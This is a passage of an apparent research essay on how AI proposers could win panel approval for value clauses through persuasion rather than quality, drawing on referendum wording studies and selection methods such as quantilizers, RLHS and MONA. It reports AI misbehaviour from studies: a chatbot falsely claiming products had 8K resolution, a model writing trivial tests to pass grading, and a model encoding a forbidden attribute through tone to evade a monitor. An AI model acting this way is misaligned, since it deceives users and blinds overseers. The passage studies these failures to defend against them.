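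A panel that votes on a value proposal right after reading the explanation is in the same position as the survey respondents, so the proposer would not suffer this loss. Campaign adverts also have to compete with party loyalty, whereas few panel members will have a settled view on when an assistant may delay a request.

### Ballot wording

Voters in a referendum read the question moments before they answer it, so its wording is particularly influential. In 2016 Pennsylvania voted on raising the retirement age of its judges from 70 to 75. The original question mentioned the existing limit of 70, but the version on the November ballot did not. *Ballot initiatives* reports a Franklin & Marshall College Poll that gave registered voters one of three versions. "Yes" received 64% with the November wording, 45% with the original wording, and 37% with a version the pollsters wrote in everyday language.

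Although the November wording was accurate, voters might have thought they were imposing a limit on judges instead of relaxing one. An override clause that stated only that the assistant "may delay harmful requests for no more than 24 hours" could likewise win votes from people who did not know that the current rule allows no delay.

Official language can also reduce support. In *Ballot initiative experiment*, from the same poll, a question drafted by the state's officials received 31% support, while a version in everyday language received 42%. So there is no simple correction for legalistic wording, and someone has to test each question.

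In the Pennsylvania election, the retirement measure passed with about 51% of the vote, far below the 64% in the poll. Many people had presumably learned more about it by then. In another survey experiment, ballot wording could change the result even on contentious questions of individual rights, but its effect became much smaller once respondents saw which well-known interest groups supported or opposed the measure. Credible endorsements play a similar part in Lupia's model of agenda setting.

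### Rival frames

In an election, the other side can answer a tested message with one of its own. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied such contests in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). Participants read arguments for and against proposals such as limits on urban growth. The researchers had asked other people which arguments were strong, then varied how many strong and weak ones each participant read.

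Strong arguments persuaded participants more than weak ones, even when participants read the weak ones more often. When both sides had a strong argument, participants tended to end up near the views they would have held without either. A weak argument could backfire when set against a strong one. In later work on arguments heard weeks apart, Chong and Druckman found that many people gave most weight to the one they had heard last. So it would matter whether a panel hears from critics of the override clause on the day of the vote or a month earlier.

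In these experiments, an argument's strength means how convincing people found it, which is closer to approval than to soundness. Two equally convincing but misleading explanations might cancel each other out and leave the panel no better informed. Still, an opponent can bring up what the proposer leaves out.

Opponents can also persuade voters to reject a good proposal. Early in 2010, polls showed majority support in Washington State for a measure to create an income tax on the rich. The state had no income tax, so opponents could warn that the new one might later be extended to everyone else. Support fell steeply during the campaign, and voters rejected the measure. Whether the warning informed voters or frightened them depends on how likely that extension was. A fall in approval after voters hear both sides doesn't by itself show that the first rating was inflated.

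Some proposals attract more capable opponents than others. Lawyers, Guns & Money quotes an argument that supporters of the estate tax never seemed as good at spreading their message as its opponents. According to Big Think, Democrats tried to rename the tax after the heiress Paris Hilton, but few people remember that label.

### How the Electoral Commission tests questions

The UK's Electoral Commission, an independent body that reports to Parliament, examines questions before a referendum. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires it to publish its views on whether a proposed question is intelligible. It reads this duty broadly and also checks whether the wording is neutral. It can suggest different wording but can't change what the vote is about. Parliament or the government makes the final decision.

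The Electoral Commission's *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010) describes how the Commission tests a referendum question, which takes about ten weeks. Under its guidelines, a question should be easy to understand, to the point and unambiguous, and should not mislead voters or encourage them to favour one answer. In interviews and focus groups, members of the public answer the question as if they were voting, mark difficult words, explain what they think it means, and suggest improvements. The Commission also consults political parties, likely campaigners on both sides, and experts on plain language and accessibility.

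A message tester wants to know how people will vote after reading a text. The Commission's researchers focused on what people understood and deliberately did not study how they would vote. If two versions of a question were equally clear but one won more support, this procedure would give no reason to choose the more popular one.

The Welsh question was whether people agreed that the Assembly should be able to make laws in all "devolved areas" without Parliament's consent each time. Some participants took "devolved" to mean "deprived" or "developing". Others thought they were voting on independence or new taxes. In its redraft, the Commission explained the current arrangement and what would follow from a "yes" or a "no". To correct the misunderstandings, it added that, whatever the result, the Assembly could not make laws on defence or tax. It listed examples in alphabetical order to stay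 neutral.

A developer could present the override clause to a panel in this form. The text would explain what the assistant does now when someone cancels her check-ups, what it would do under the clause, and what it would do if the panel voted no. It would also correct mistakes that turned up in interviews, even if the corrections reduced support for the clause.

For the 2014 referendum, the Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes how researchers tested it in late 2012 by interviewing 203 people and running ten focus groups with 62 more. People found the question clear and could answer it as they intended, but both supporters and opponents of independence thought that "Do you agree" leaned towards "yes". One voter quoted in Ashcroft's *Electoral Commission rejects SNP's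 biased referendum question* (2013) felt that saying no "goes against the grain with that word". On the Electoral Commission's advice, the question became "Should Scotland be an independent country?"

Participants expected the original wording to affect only people who were very unsure or easily led. The Commission still had it changed because a question "must be, and be seen to be, neutral", as its Scottish commissioner, John McCormick, said in The Courier's *Electoral Commission rejects Scottish Government’s independence referendum question*. A losing side that thinks the wording was biased has a reason to reject the result, even if the wording changed no votes.

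The government's bill for the referendum on European Union membership proposed the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "yes" and "no". The Electoral Commission (2015) assessed the question using five focus groups, 24 long interviews, 65 shorter ones and its usual consultations. People understood the question, but some saw signs of bias because it mentioned only remaining and made "yes" the answer for the status quo. The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing "yes" and "no" with "remain" and "leave", and the government accepted.

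The Commission had judged the earlier question not significantly leading. However, Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* reports two polls from 2015 that gave different wordings to randomly split samples. In one, "yes" led by 18 points while "remain" led by 10. In the other, "yes" led by 27 and "stay in" by 18. The samples were small, but a change of 8 or 9 points in the lead could have mattered in a referendum that Leave won by about 4. The effect would probably have been smaller after a long, noisy campaign.

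Interviews with a hundred people can reveal why a question seems unfair, but they can't measure a shift of that size. Split polls can measure it, but they don't establish which wording is neutral. In *EU referendum* (2013), the Conservative politician John Redwood complained that the Commission had been inconsistent. It had allowed a Scottish question that did not mention that Scotland was currently part of the UK and gave "yes" to those who wanted to leave, he wrote, while its proposals on Europe did the reverse. Naming both options, as the final European question did, avoids giving "yes" to either side. The override clause could likewise be put to a panel with the answers "let the assistant delay the request" and "require the assistant to comply".

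### What changes with an AI proposer

A campaign that makes twenty adverts at $15,000 each spends $300,000 before testing any of them. A language model can write a thousand explanations of the override clause for a small fraction of that, so the main expense becomes paying respondents. At $2.50 per respondent and 400 respondents per explanation, testing twenty explanations costs $20,000 and testing a thousand costs $1 million.

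Simulated respondents, such as the customers in El and Zou's experiments, remove most of this cost, and their overall preferences can come close to those of real people. For a 2024 paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 US survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects.

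Predicting the answers of particular people is harder than predicting those of the public as a whole. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025) compared people's answers with those of models that had extensive information about each person. The correlation averaged about 0.2 across 164 outcomes, and the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. A developer can therefore estimate what the public will like more reliably than it can predict the votes of ten known panel members, unless those members also explain their objections.

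A fairly inaccurate simulation could still be useful to a proposer because it makes testing so many variants affordable. Suppose that explanations vary in persuasiveness as much as campaign adverts do, with a standard deviation of 0.51 times the average effect, and follow a bell curve. If *r* is the correlation between an explanation's score in the test and its true persuasiveness, the winner's expected effect, as a multiple of the average, is

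1 + 0.51 × *r* × *m*(n).

Picking the best of twenty explanations with a perfect test on real people gives 1 + 0.51 × 1.87, or 1.95, times the average effect. A simulated test of a thousand gives the same result if *r* is 0.58, and 2.4 times the average if *r* is 0.85. But the correlation of 0.85 covers experiments on many different subjects, and telling apart a thousand similar explanations of one clause is probably much harder. If *r* were 0.3, the simulated test would give only 1.5 times the average, and the developer would do better to test a few explanations on people.

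An AI proposer can also converse with people rather than show them a fixed text. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with AI systems moved people's views on policies by about 13 points, while the campaign adverts moved vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The two outcomes aren't equivalent, since a vote for a familiar candidate is harder to change than an opinion about a policy, but the gap is large.

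The biggest difference from politics may be the lack of an opponent. Candidates have rivals who test their own messages, and most referendums have two campaigns. A panel considering the override clause hears from a critic only if the developer or someone else arranges it. If that critic were a patients' group with one volunteer writer, it would face an explanation selected from a thousand, much as a poor campaign faces one that can afford to test its messages. To compete equally, the group would need the same drafting model, the same simulated respondents, and as much of the panel's time.

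## Limiting how hard drafts are selected

If long searches find drafts that only look good, a developer could search less. The main advantage of a limit is that it works even when nobody can recognise a misleading explanation. But the developer has to count honestly how much selection has already happened, and needs a rule for choosing among the remaining drafts.

### Counting every attempt

Suppose the panel wrongly accepts a bad draft 5% of the time. If a developer submits 20 bad drafts and the panel's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

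1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

To bring this back down to 5%, the panel would have to accept only 0.26% of bad drafts at each vote. Few panels could become 20 times more accurate, so limiting resubmissions is easier.

A panel's mistakes won't be fully independent of each other. If it rejects the override clause as paternalistic, it will probably reject the same text again, which lowers the 64%. But a proposer that revises the clause after reading the objections could raise that figure.

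A limit on resubmissions also stops some good drafts. Suppose a good draft has only a 50% chance of acceptance each time it is submitted, because panel members misread it or run out of time. If the votes are independent, the results would be as follows:

| Attempts allowed | Good drafts eventually accepted | Bad drafts eventually accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 64% |

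Three attempts would be a reasonable compromise. The limit has to apply to the issue, because the developer could reset a limit on the text by renaming the clause.

The panel sees only the last stage of selection. A developer might generate 50 explanations, submit the one that simulated approvers like best, and do this five times. The panel then votes on five of the 250 explanations that the base drafter wrote. If 1 explanation in 10,000 is harmful, the chance that the 250 include a harmful one is about 2.5%, compared with 0.05% if the drafter had written only five. Drafts that the developer discarded while trying out prompts also count toward the total.

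Screening on simulated approvers also makes the panel's 5% error rate misleading, because that rate applies to ordinary bad drafts, not to bad drafts that have already passed a simulation of the panel. If the simulation makes many of the same mistakes as the panel, the panel could accept far more than 5% of these drafts at the first vote.

### Divergence from the base drafter

The usual measure of selection strength is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more likely selection made each draft, averaged over the selected drafts. For best-of-n, the formula given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.8 nats when n = 16 (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Selection has then made the typical selected draft about six times as likely.

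*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound, not an exact value as was commonly claimed. If a base drafter can write only two explanations, each half the time, selection can at most always pick the more popular one. The divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of drafts increases. The formula is nearly exact when the base drafter rarely writes the same text twice, as with long explanations.

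The divergence does not show what the selection favours. For best-of-16, it is at most 1.8 whether someone keeps the draft a panel likes most or the one careful reviewers judge best. Because the divergence is an average, it can also stay low while a rare draft becomes much more common.

This matters for training, where developers often subtract a multiple β of the KL divergence from the score. The best response to that penalty is to give each draft a probability proportional to

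base probability × e^(score/β).

A draft that scores 9.2β above all the others becomes about 10,000 times as likely relative to them. If the base drafter wrote it once in 10,000 attempts, the trained proposer will write it about half the time. Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can fail in this way when errors are heavy-tailed.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, mention an alternative from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies*, which is to penalise the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the average, over the base drafter's output, of the squared relative change in each draft's probability, so making a rare draft much more common incurs a large penalty. A formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) implies that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n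 is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 7.3 for n = 16.

Suppose 1 base draft in 10,000 is harmful, and a developer lets a trained proposer depart from the base drafter only as far as best-of-16 might. The worst-case rate of harmful drafts then depends on how the developer measures that departure.

| What the developer limits | Largest possible share of harmful drafts |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, to 1.8 | 26% |
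| Chi-squared divergence, to 7.3 | 2.7% |
| The increase in any draft's probability, to 16 times | 0.16% |

### Taking an acceptable draft

The simplest kind of satisficing is to take the first draft that meets a set standard. A commenter suggested this for Armstrong's worlds, and Armstrong thought it better than optimising over a thousand random worlds. For the override clause, the panel could read the base drafter's versions one at a time and stop at the first one it accepts.

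The risk of accepting a harmful draft depends on how often the panel accepts drafts. Suppose 1 draft in 10,000 is harmful but so persuasive that every panel would accept it. If the panel accepts 30% of all drafts, the first one it accepts has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being harmful. If it accepts only 1 in 1,000, that chance is 1 in 10. A higher standard increases the risk here because it filters out ordinary drafts but not the harmful ones. It reduces the risk only when harmful drafts are less able than good ones to meet it.

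Satisficing also does not specify how the proposer searches. A proposer asked for a clause that the panel will rate at least 7 out of 10 could write a million versions and submit the most popular one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes the objection that maximising can be an extremely effective way to satisfice.

Armstrong also considered restricting the search. Searching a thousand random worlds would be fairly safe but would probably turn up no good ones, and he guessed that finding a good one would take at least a trillion. His solution was to search only among options that people already have reason to consider. For example, 25 important yes-or-no decisions give about 33 million possible futures, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them. This works only if none of the options is itself an AI that optimises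 for approval.

A developer could treat the override clause the same way. Five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the assistant may delay a request and whether it must comply when the user repeats it, give 32 possible clauses. If the developer fixes plain wording for all of them before any vote, the clauses are selected by what they do, with no search for appealing phrases. The questions could still favour one answer, so someone would need to test them as the Electoral Commission tests referendum questions.

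### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which limits the search as well as the standard. It ranks the base drafter's output by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. For q = 1%, a developer could generate 1,000 versions of the override clause, keep the ten that raters like best, and pick one of them at random. At q = 100%, this is the same as using the base drafter alone, and as q approaches zero, it approaches choosing the draft raters like best.

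The guarantee has a short proof. Let *D*(*d*) be the probability that the base drafter writes draft *d*, *Q*(*d*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and *h*(*d*) the harm it would do, which is zero or more. The quantilizer never picks a draft below the cut-off. Above it, every draft keeps its relative frequency, so its probability is *D*(*d*)/q. (A draft exactly at the cut-off may get less.) For every draft, therefore,

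*Q*(*d*) ≤ *D*(*d*)/q.

Multiplying both sides by *h*(*d*) and adding up over all drafts gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base drafter.

A 10% quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times the base drafter's, and a 1% quantilizer's is at most 100 times. These limits hold even if nobody knows which drafts are harmful or why. According to MIRI, Taylor also proves that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

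Best-of-n has a similar cap, because a draft can win only if it is among the n candidates, which makes it at most n times as likely as before. For a harmful and irresistible draft that the base drafter writes once in 10,000 attempts, the figures are:

| Procedure | Chance of selecting the harmful draft |
|---|---|
| One draft, no selection | 0.01% |
| Best-of-100 | 1% |
| 1% quantilizer | 1% |
| Best-of-10,000 | 63% |

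Best-of-100 and the 1% quantilizer have the same cap, but the quantilizer's pick scores slightly higher on approval. If approval scores follow a bell curve, its pick averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. The developer has to accept the first random draw, because redrawing until it likes the result would add more selection.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of performance. For value drafts, suppose that ratings never understate quality and that base drafts are overrated by *k* points on average. The expected quality of the quantilizer's pick is then at least

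average approval of the top fraction − *k*/q.

Suppose base drafts have an average rating of 5 out of 10 but deserve 4.8, so *k* is 0.2. If the top 10% have an average rating of 7.5, a 10% quantilizer's pick has an expected quality of at least 7.5 − 0.2/0.1 = 5.5, which is better than the base average of 4.8. If the top 1% have an average rating of 8.5, the lower bound for a 1% quantilizer is 8.5 − 0.2/0.01 = −11.5, which is useless because it falls below the bottom of the rating scale.

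The 10% quantilizer's guarantee depends on ratings never understating quality, but they do understate the quality of a good clause with a dry, legalistic explanation. If some drafts deserve up to 0.1 points more than they get, and the average overrating is still 0.2, the guarantee falls by another 0.9 points under Carey's formula, to 4.6, which is below an ordinary draft. If there is no limit to how much ratings can understate quality, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and an unselected draft has the best guarantee.

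Carey tested quantilizers on three computer tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. The quantilizers imitated only the human demonstrations that scored highest on a flawed measure. In the hopping task, this measure rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. A 1% quantilizer also hopped much better than an agent that imitated every demonstration, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than such an agent at driving and at pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization beat the baselines on these tasks, which overstates the results.

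LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. It is difficult to find a safe set of ordinary actions for an AI that acts in the world. The problem is easier for value drafts, because a developer can sample as many as it likes from a language model.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The cap limits harm only if the base drafter rarely produces harmful drafts. Suppose a developer has already trained the base drafter on approval, and harmful, irresistible drafts now make up 2% of its output instead of 0.01%. The guaranteed upper bound on a 1% quantilizer's chance of picking one is then 100 × 2%, or 200%, which rules out nothing. The harmful drafts fill the entire top 1%, so the quantilizer picks one every time. Best-of-100 picks one 87% of the time.

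This may happen unintentionally, since most commercial language models have already been trained on human ratings. A developer could use a model without such training, but it might write worse clauses. Drafts by people could serve as the base instead, though lobbyists and campaigners also write to win approval.

The cap also does little about faults that are common from the start, so quantilizing protects people better against rare, elaborate manipulation than against ordinary omissions. If half of the base drafter's explanations leave out the woman who wants to cancel her check-ups, and panels prefer those explanations, the top 10% may all leave her out.

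Repeated use further weakens the protection a quantilizer gives. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a 1% quantilizer picks each of a constitution's 100 clauses, and each pick has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 63%, as high as for best-of-10,000 on a single clause. Treating the whole constitution as one draft would avoid this, but would give up control over individual clauses.

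Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has explored recursive quantilization, in which the result of one round of quantilizing helps set up the next. If a developer used each round's output as the next round's base, the caps would multiply, and three rounds at 10% could make a draft 1,000 times as likely as under the original base. Each round would look mild by itself, so the developer would need to consider their combined effect.

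### Quantilizing the questions an AI asks

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy applies quantilization to a process much like submitting value proposals. In her scheme, an AI learns what a user wants by asking questions in a formal language. The questions would be too complex for most people, so the AI adds an explanation in ordinary language and has to convince the user that the explanation is accurate. The user accepts, rejects or grades the explanation, and answers the question if they can.

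Kosoy recognises that a question could manipulate the user. She would have the AI quantilize its questions, assuming that finding a useful question takes much less optimisation than finding a malicious one. If so, some value of q is large enough to avoid malicious questions and small enough to find useful ones. To guard against deceptive explanations, she suggests that the AI also write a rebuttal of each explanation it gives. As the AI learns more about what corrupts the user's answers, it could better avoid questions that do so.

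Her assumption is plausible for a message that overwhelms any reader, since few ordinary texts do that. It is less plausible for value proposals, where misleading readers may be easier than informing them. An explanation of the override clause that mentions only the user in a suicidal crisis is shorter than one that also covers the woman with the check-ups, and a base drafter could easily write the shorter one by chance. In that case, no value of q separates useful explanations from misleading ones.

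### Choosing n and hedging

A developer who can measure quality on a sample of drafts can calculate the limit. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses the approval scores and true quality of a set of outputs to calculate the number of drafts to choose from, n, that gives the best expected quality.

For example, rank drafts by approval from 0 to 1. Suppose that quality equals a draft's rank, except that the top 5% are popular only because they mislead, and have a quality of 0. The expected quality of the best of n is then

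n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n + 1).

An unselected draft averages 0.45. The best of four averages 0.62, the highest average for any best-of-n selection. The best of twenty averages only 0.32. A quantilizer that picks from the top 31% averages 0.69, because it is less likely than best-of-four to pick a draft from the misleading top 5%.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can respond to stronger selection: it can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state that any bounded measure of quality changes direction at most once, but this needs a further assumption. If quality rises, falls and rises again as approval increases, it can change direction twice as n increases in best-of-n selection, and a developer who stopped at the first peak might miss higher quality at a larger n.

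Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is 0, every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n, which always picks the highest-scoring candidate. In one experiment with 60,000 generated responses, the score was deliberately made misleading for only the top 5%. With the best λ, average true reward was 10% higher than with ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Finding that λ required true reward scores, which for value drafts would mean having people study a sample at length.

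Soft selection works less well unless its setting is perfectly tuned. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, with 75 candidates at a time. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest. Soft selection also lets a draft that scores far above the rest keep most of its advantage, whereas a quantilizer treats all drafts above the cut-off alike.

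Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply a chi-squared penalty when choosing among drafts, which requires no retraining. They prove that their method does not get worse as the number of drafts grows, whereas best-of-n can. They also show that any method's results depend on how often the base model produces good drafts. If 1 draft in 100 is good, the expected quality that any method can guarantee falls short of the good drafts' quality by at least 2.5 times the score's typical error. Improving the base model so that 1 draft in 25 is good halves this minimum shortfall.

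A limit on divergence treats all unusual drafts alike, including unusually good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this is too conservative, and they penalise individual answers instead. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The worse the network predicts those features for a new answer, the more they subtract from that answer's score.

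On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On a harder set of reasoning problems, accuracy without the penalty fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model gave 22.1% at 512 candidates, so selecting with a poor reward model can be less accurate than selecting without one.

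For value drafts, the penalty would probably discourage strange texts that exploit a reward model's quirks. It would not discourage a fluent, ordinary-looking explanation that leaves out an important case, and it could penalise a clause with a new and better idea.

### What a limit costs

Suppose a developer stops at ten drafts instead of a thousand to avoid a rare harmful one. In the earlier example where persuasion and quality were independent, this would lose more than half of the gain in quality. The limit is then worthwhile only if harmful drafts are common enough or bad enough to outweigh that loss.

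Much of the gain in popularity comes from the first few drafts. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n drafts beats a single draft from the same base drafter at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 1,000. A developer whose clause competes only with an ordinary draft therefore loses little by stopping at 16 drafts.

When developers compete, one that limits its own search would lose nearly every vote to a rival that doesn't, even if its clauses were better. For example, if two developers use the same base drafter and the same accurate approval scores, but one picks the best of 16 drafts and the other picks the best of 1,000, the first has the more popular draft only 16/1,016, or 1.6%, of the time. The same applies within a company when two teams each want their own version of the override clause to pass.

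The panel could remove the competition by running the search itself. It could choose the base drafter, set the number of drafts, generate them on its own computers, and pick one at random. Developers would supply only the instructions, but they could still test thousands of sets in private and submit those that produced the most appealing drafts. The panel would therefore need to write the instructions too, or accept them only in a short, standard form.

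## Removing the proposer's reward for persuading

The proposer is rewarded for winning the vote, whether it improved the clause or only reassured the panel, and a cap on the number of drafts doesn't change that. A developer could instead base the reward on a measure that persuasion doesn't raise.

### Scoring drafts by fidelity

Under fidelity scoring, a draft scores well if it predicts judgements that people have already made. For the override clause, a developer could ask 1,000 people what an assistant should do in particular cases, such as when the woman asks it to cancel her check-ups. A language model would then apply each candidate clause to the same cases. The clause that matched the most answers would go to the panel for a single vote. The explanation doesn't affect the score, and the proposer can't influence answers that people have already given, as in OpenAI's automated loop.

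*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) scores lists of principles in this way, by how well they predict people's choices between two responses.

In the earlier example, where quality and persuasion were independent, the most approved of a thousand drafts had an expected *V* and *P* of 2.16 each. Suppose fidelity equals quality plus an error that has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to persuasion. The draft with the highest fidelity then has an expected *V* of 3.24/√2 = 2.29 and an expected *P* of 0, the base drafter's average. The panel's vote is also more informative, because the developer has not selected drafts to pass it.

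This depends on how good the fidelity measure is. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested such lists on three collections of people's choices between AI responses, using six language models. The lists predicted about 65% of new choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Lists with quite different contents could predict equally well, so a developer with a stake in the content could submit the one it prefers and truthfully cite its score.

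The score of a list of principles depends partly on the model that applies it. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model's verdicts with a simple count, in which each principle favours one response or neither and the majority wins. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time. Where a list is vague, the language model can fill the gaps with its own predictions of what people like. The clause "support what the user truly wants" might therefore score very well, because the model supplies all the content. A developer could guard against this by requiring a list to score well with several models and with the simple count.

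Different models can apply the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, while repeated runs of the same model agreed 81% of the time. Clifford and colleagues rewrote weak principles using examples where they had failed. Agreement between the language model and the simple count rose to 78%, but the language model's accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

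Strong selection inflates fidelity as well as approval. The researchers picked the 30 principles that together best predicted a set of known choices by simple count. Accuracy was 69.5% on those choices and 60.7% on new ones. The developer therefore has to measure fidelity on judgements that were not used to choose the draft.

The recorded judgements also have faults. Bell and colleagues argue that preference data underemphasise harms that are serious but rare in ordinary conversations. If only 3 of the 1,000 cases involve someone refusing medical care, a clause that gets all three wrong lowers the proposer's score by 0.3 percentage points. People may also have preferred some responses because they were soothing. A proposer scored on such data may learn to write rules that produce soothing assistants, even though it has no reason to soothe the panel.

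### Separating the drafter from the explainer

A developer who wants to keep votes as the reward could have the proposer write only the clause and have someone else explain it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training AI systems to be short-sighted, provides some support for this, noting that letting a system explain its action before people rate it can make the system more likely to exploit the raters' mistakes.

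The explanation could follow a fixed template, like the neutral referendum text that the Electoral Commission drafted for Wales, with an added line listing the users who would probably object. Alternatively, an independent writer could explain the clause and receive the same fee whatever the result of the vote.

A template can help even if it doesn't remove persuasion entirely. In the earlier example where selection lowered quality, *P* had a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with *V*. If the template halved that standard deviation and left the correlation unchanged, the expected quality of the most approved of a thousand drafts would rise from −0.38 to 1.26.

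The proposer could still gain votes through the clause itself, by using vague wording or leaving out a safeguard that reminds people of a risk. A template can't include a question nobody thought to ask. An independent writer might think of it, but might also explain a good clause badly. And if the developer keeps hiring the writers whose clauses pass, the explanations will again be under pressure to persuade.

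### Judging after the consequences

When the panel votes on a clause, it is partly predicting how the clause will work out, and a persuasive explanation can make that prediction too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing people an outcome before they give a rating. The outcome can be simulated, so nobody has to suffer the consequences of bad advice.

They tested this on a chatbot that advised shoppers choosing among three products. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask the chatbot about the products' features. Another language model played the shopper, decided what to buy, and compared pairs of conversations. It compared them immediately under ordinary training, but under hindsight training it was first told whether the product met the requirement. The measure of true utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase,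 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

When trained on immediate ratings, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters learned to satisfy shoppers while harming them. In one example, it falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. On a scale from −1 to 1, average satisfaction reached 0.97 while true utility fell to −0.71. When the model was trained on ratings given with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18.

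The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama 3 and trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
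| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they learned the outcome, so a vote then would not have shown which one was misleading them.

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. It determines whether the product is suitable without using anything the chatbot said about it, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by raising false hopes. Utility was still 0.12 when Llama 2 simulated the outcomes itself, compared with 0.18 when a model ten times as large simulated them.

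A developer could train a small model on the override clause, test it on several hundred simulated users, and show the panel the results. The proposer would be rewarded according to the panel's rating after seeing those results, so it would gain little from an optimistic forecast. It could still gain by choosing simulated users who make the clause look good, so someone else would need to choose them.

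A harder problem is that many of a clause's consequences come late. Liang and colleagues prove that if people see outcomes up to period *N*, their estimate of the difference between two policies can be wrong by at most

γ^(*N* + 1) × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − γ).

Here *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one period, and γ is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one period earlier. The expression without its first factor, γ^(*N* + 1), is the largest difference that two policies could ever make, so γ^(*N* + 1) is the largest share of that difference that can stay hidden. Most of what matters to a shopper happens soon after the purchase, but a clause may stay in force indefinitely. In that case, if γ is 0.99 per month, up to 88% of the difference can stay hidden after a year, and up to 30% after ten years. These are worst cases, since a bad clause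 may show its faults sooner. A simulation could cover ten years in an afternoon, but it would have to predict whether the woman who cancelled her check-ups was later glad or sorry.

The shopper's requirement was fixed beforehand, so whether the television met it is a matter of fact. But if the woman becomes ill, even a perfect simulation would show the panel only the harm her decision caused her, not whether the assistant should have respected it. A vivid account of her illness could even persuade the panel to be too protective, so it would help to show how often each outcome occurs.

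### MONA and influence over several rounds

A proposer that meets the panel repeatedly can use one round to make approval more likely in a later one. It might first submit a harsh clause so that the second looks moderate, or offer to write the panel's list of hard cases and leave out the awkward ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because a reward for the final vote also reinforces the steps that led to it.

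MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that encouragement. The reward for each step is

immediate reward + an overseer's approval of the step.

The overseer scores each step on how useful they expect it to be, and the score doesn't include any reward the system earns later. The harsh first clause would therefore get the poor score it deserves, and the proposer would gain nothing from the contrast that clause created.

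Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks where a system could cheat over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that was graded on those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. A proposer that writes the panel's hard cases before writing the clause could cheat in a similar way.

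In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

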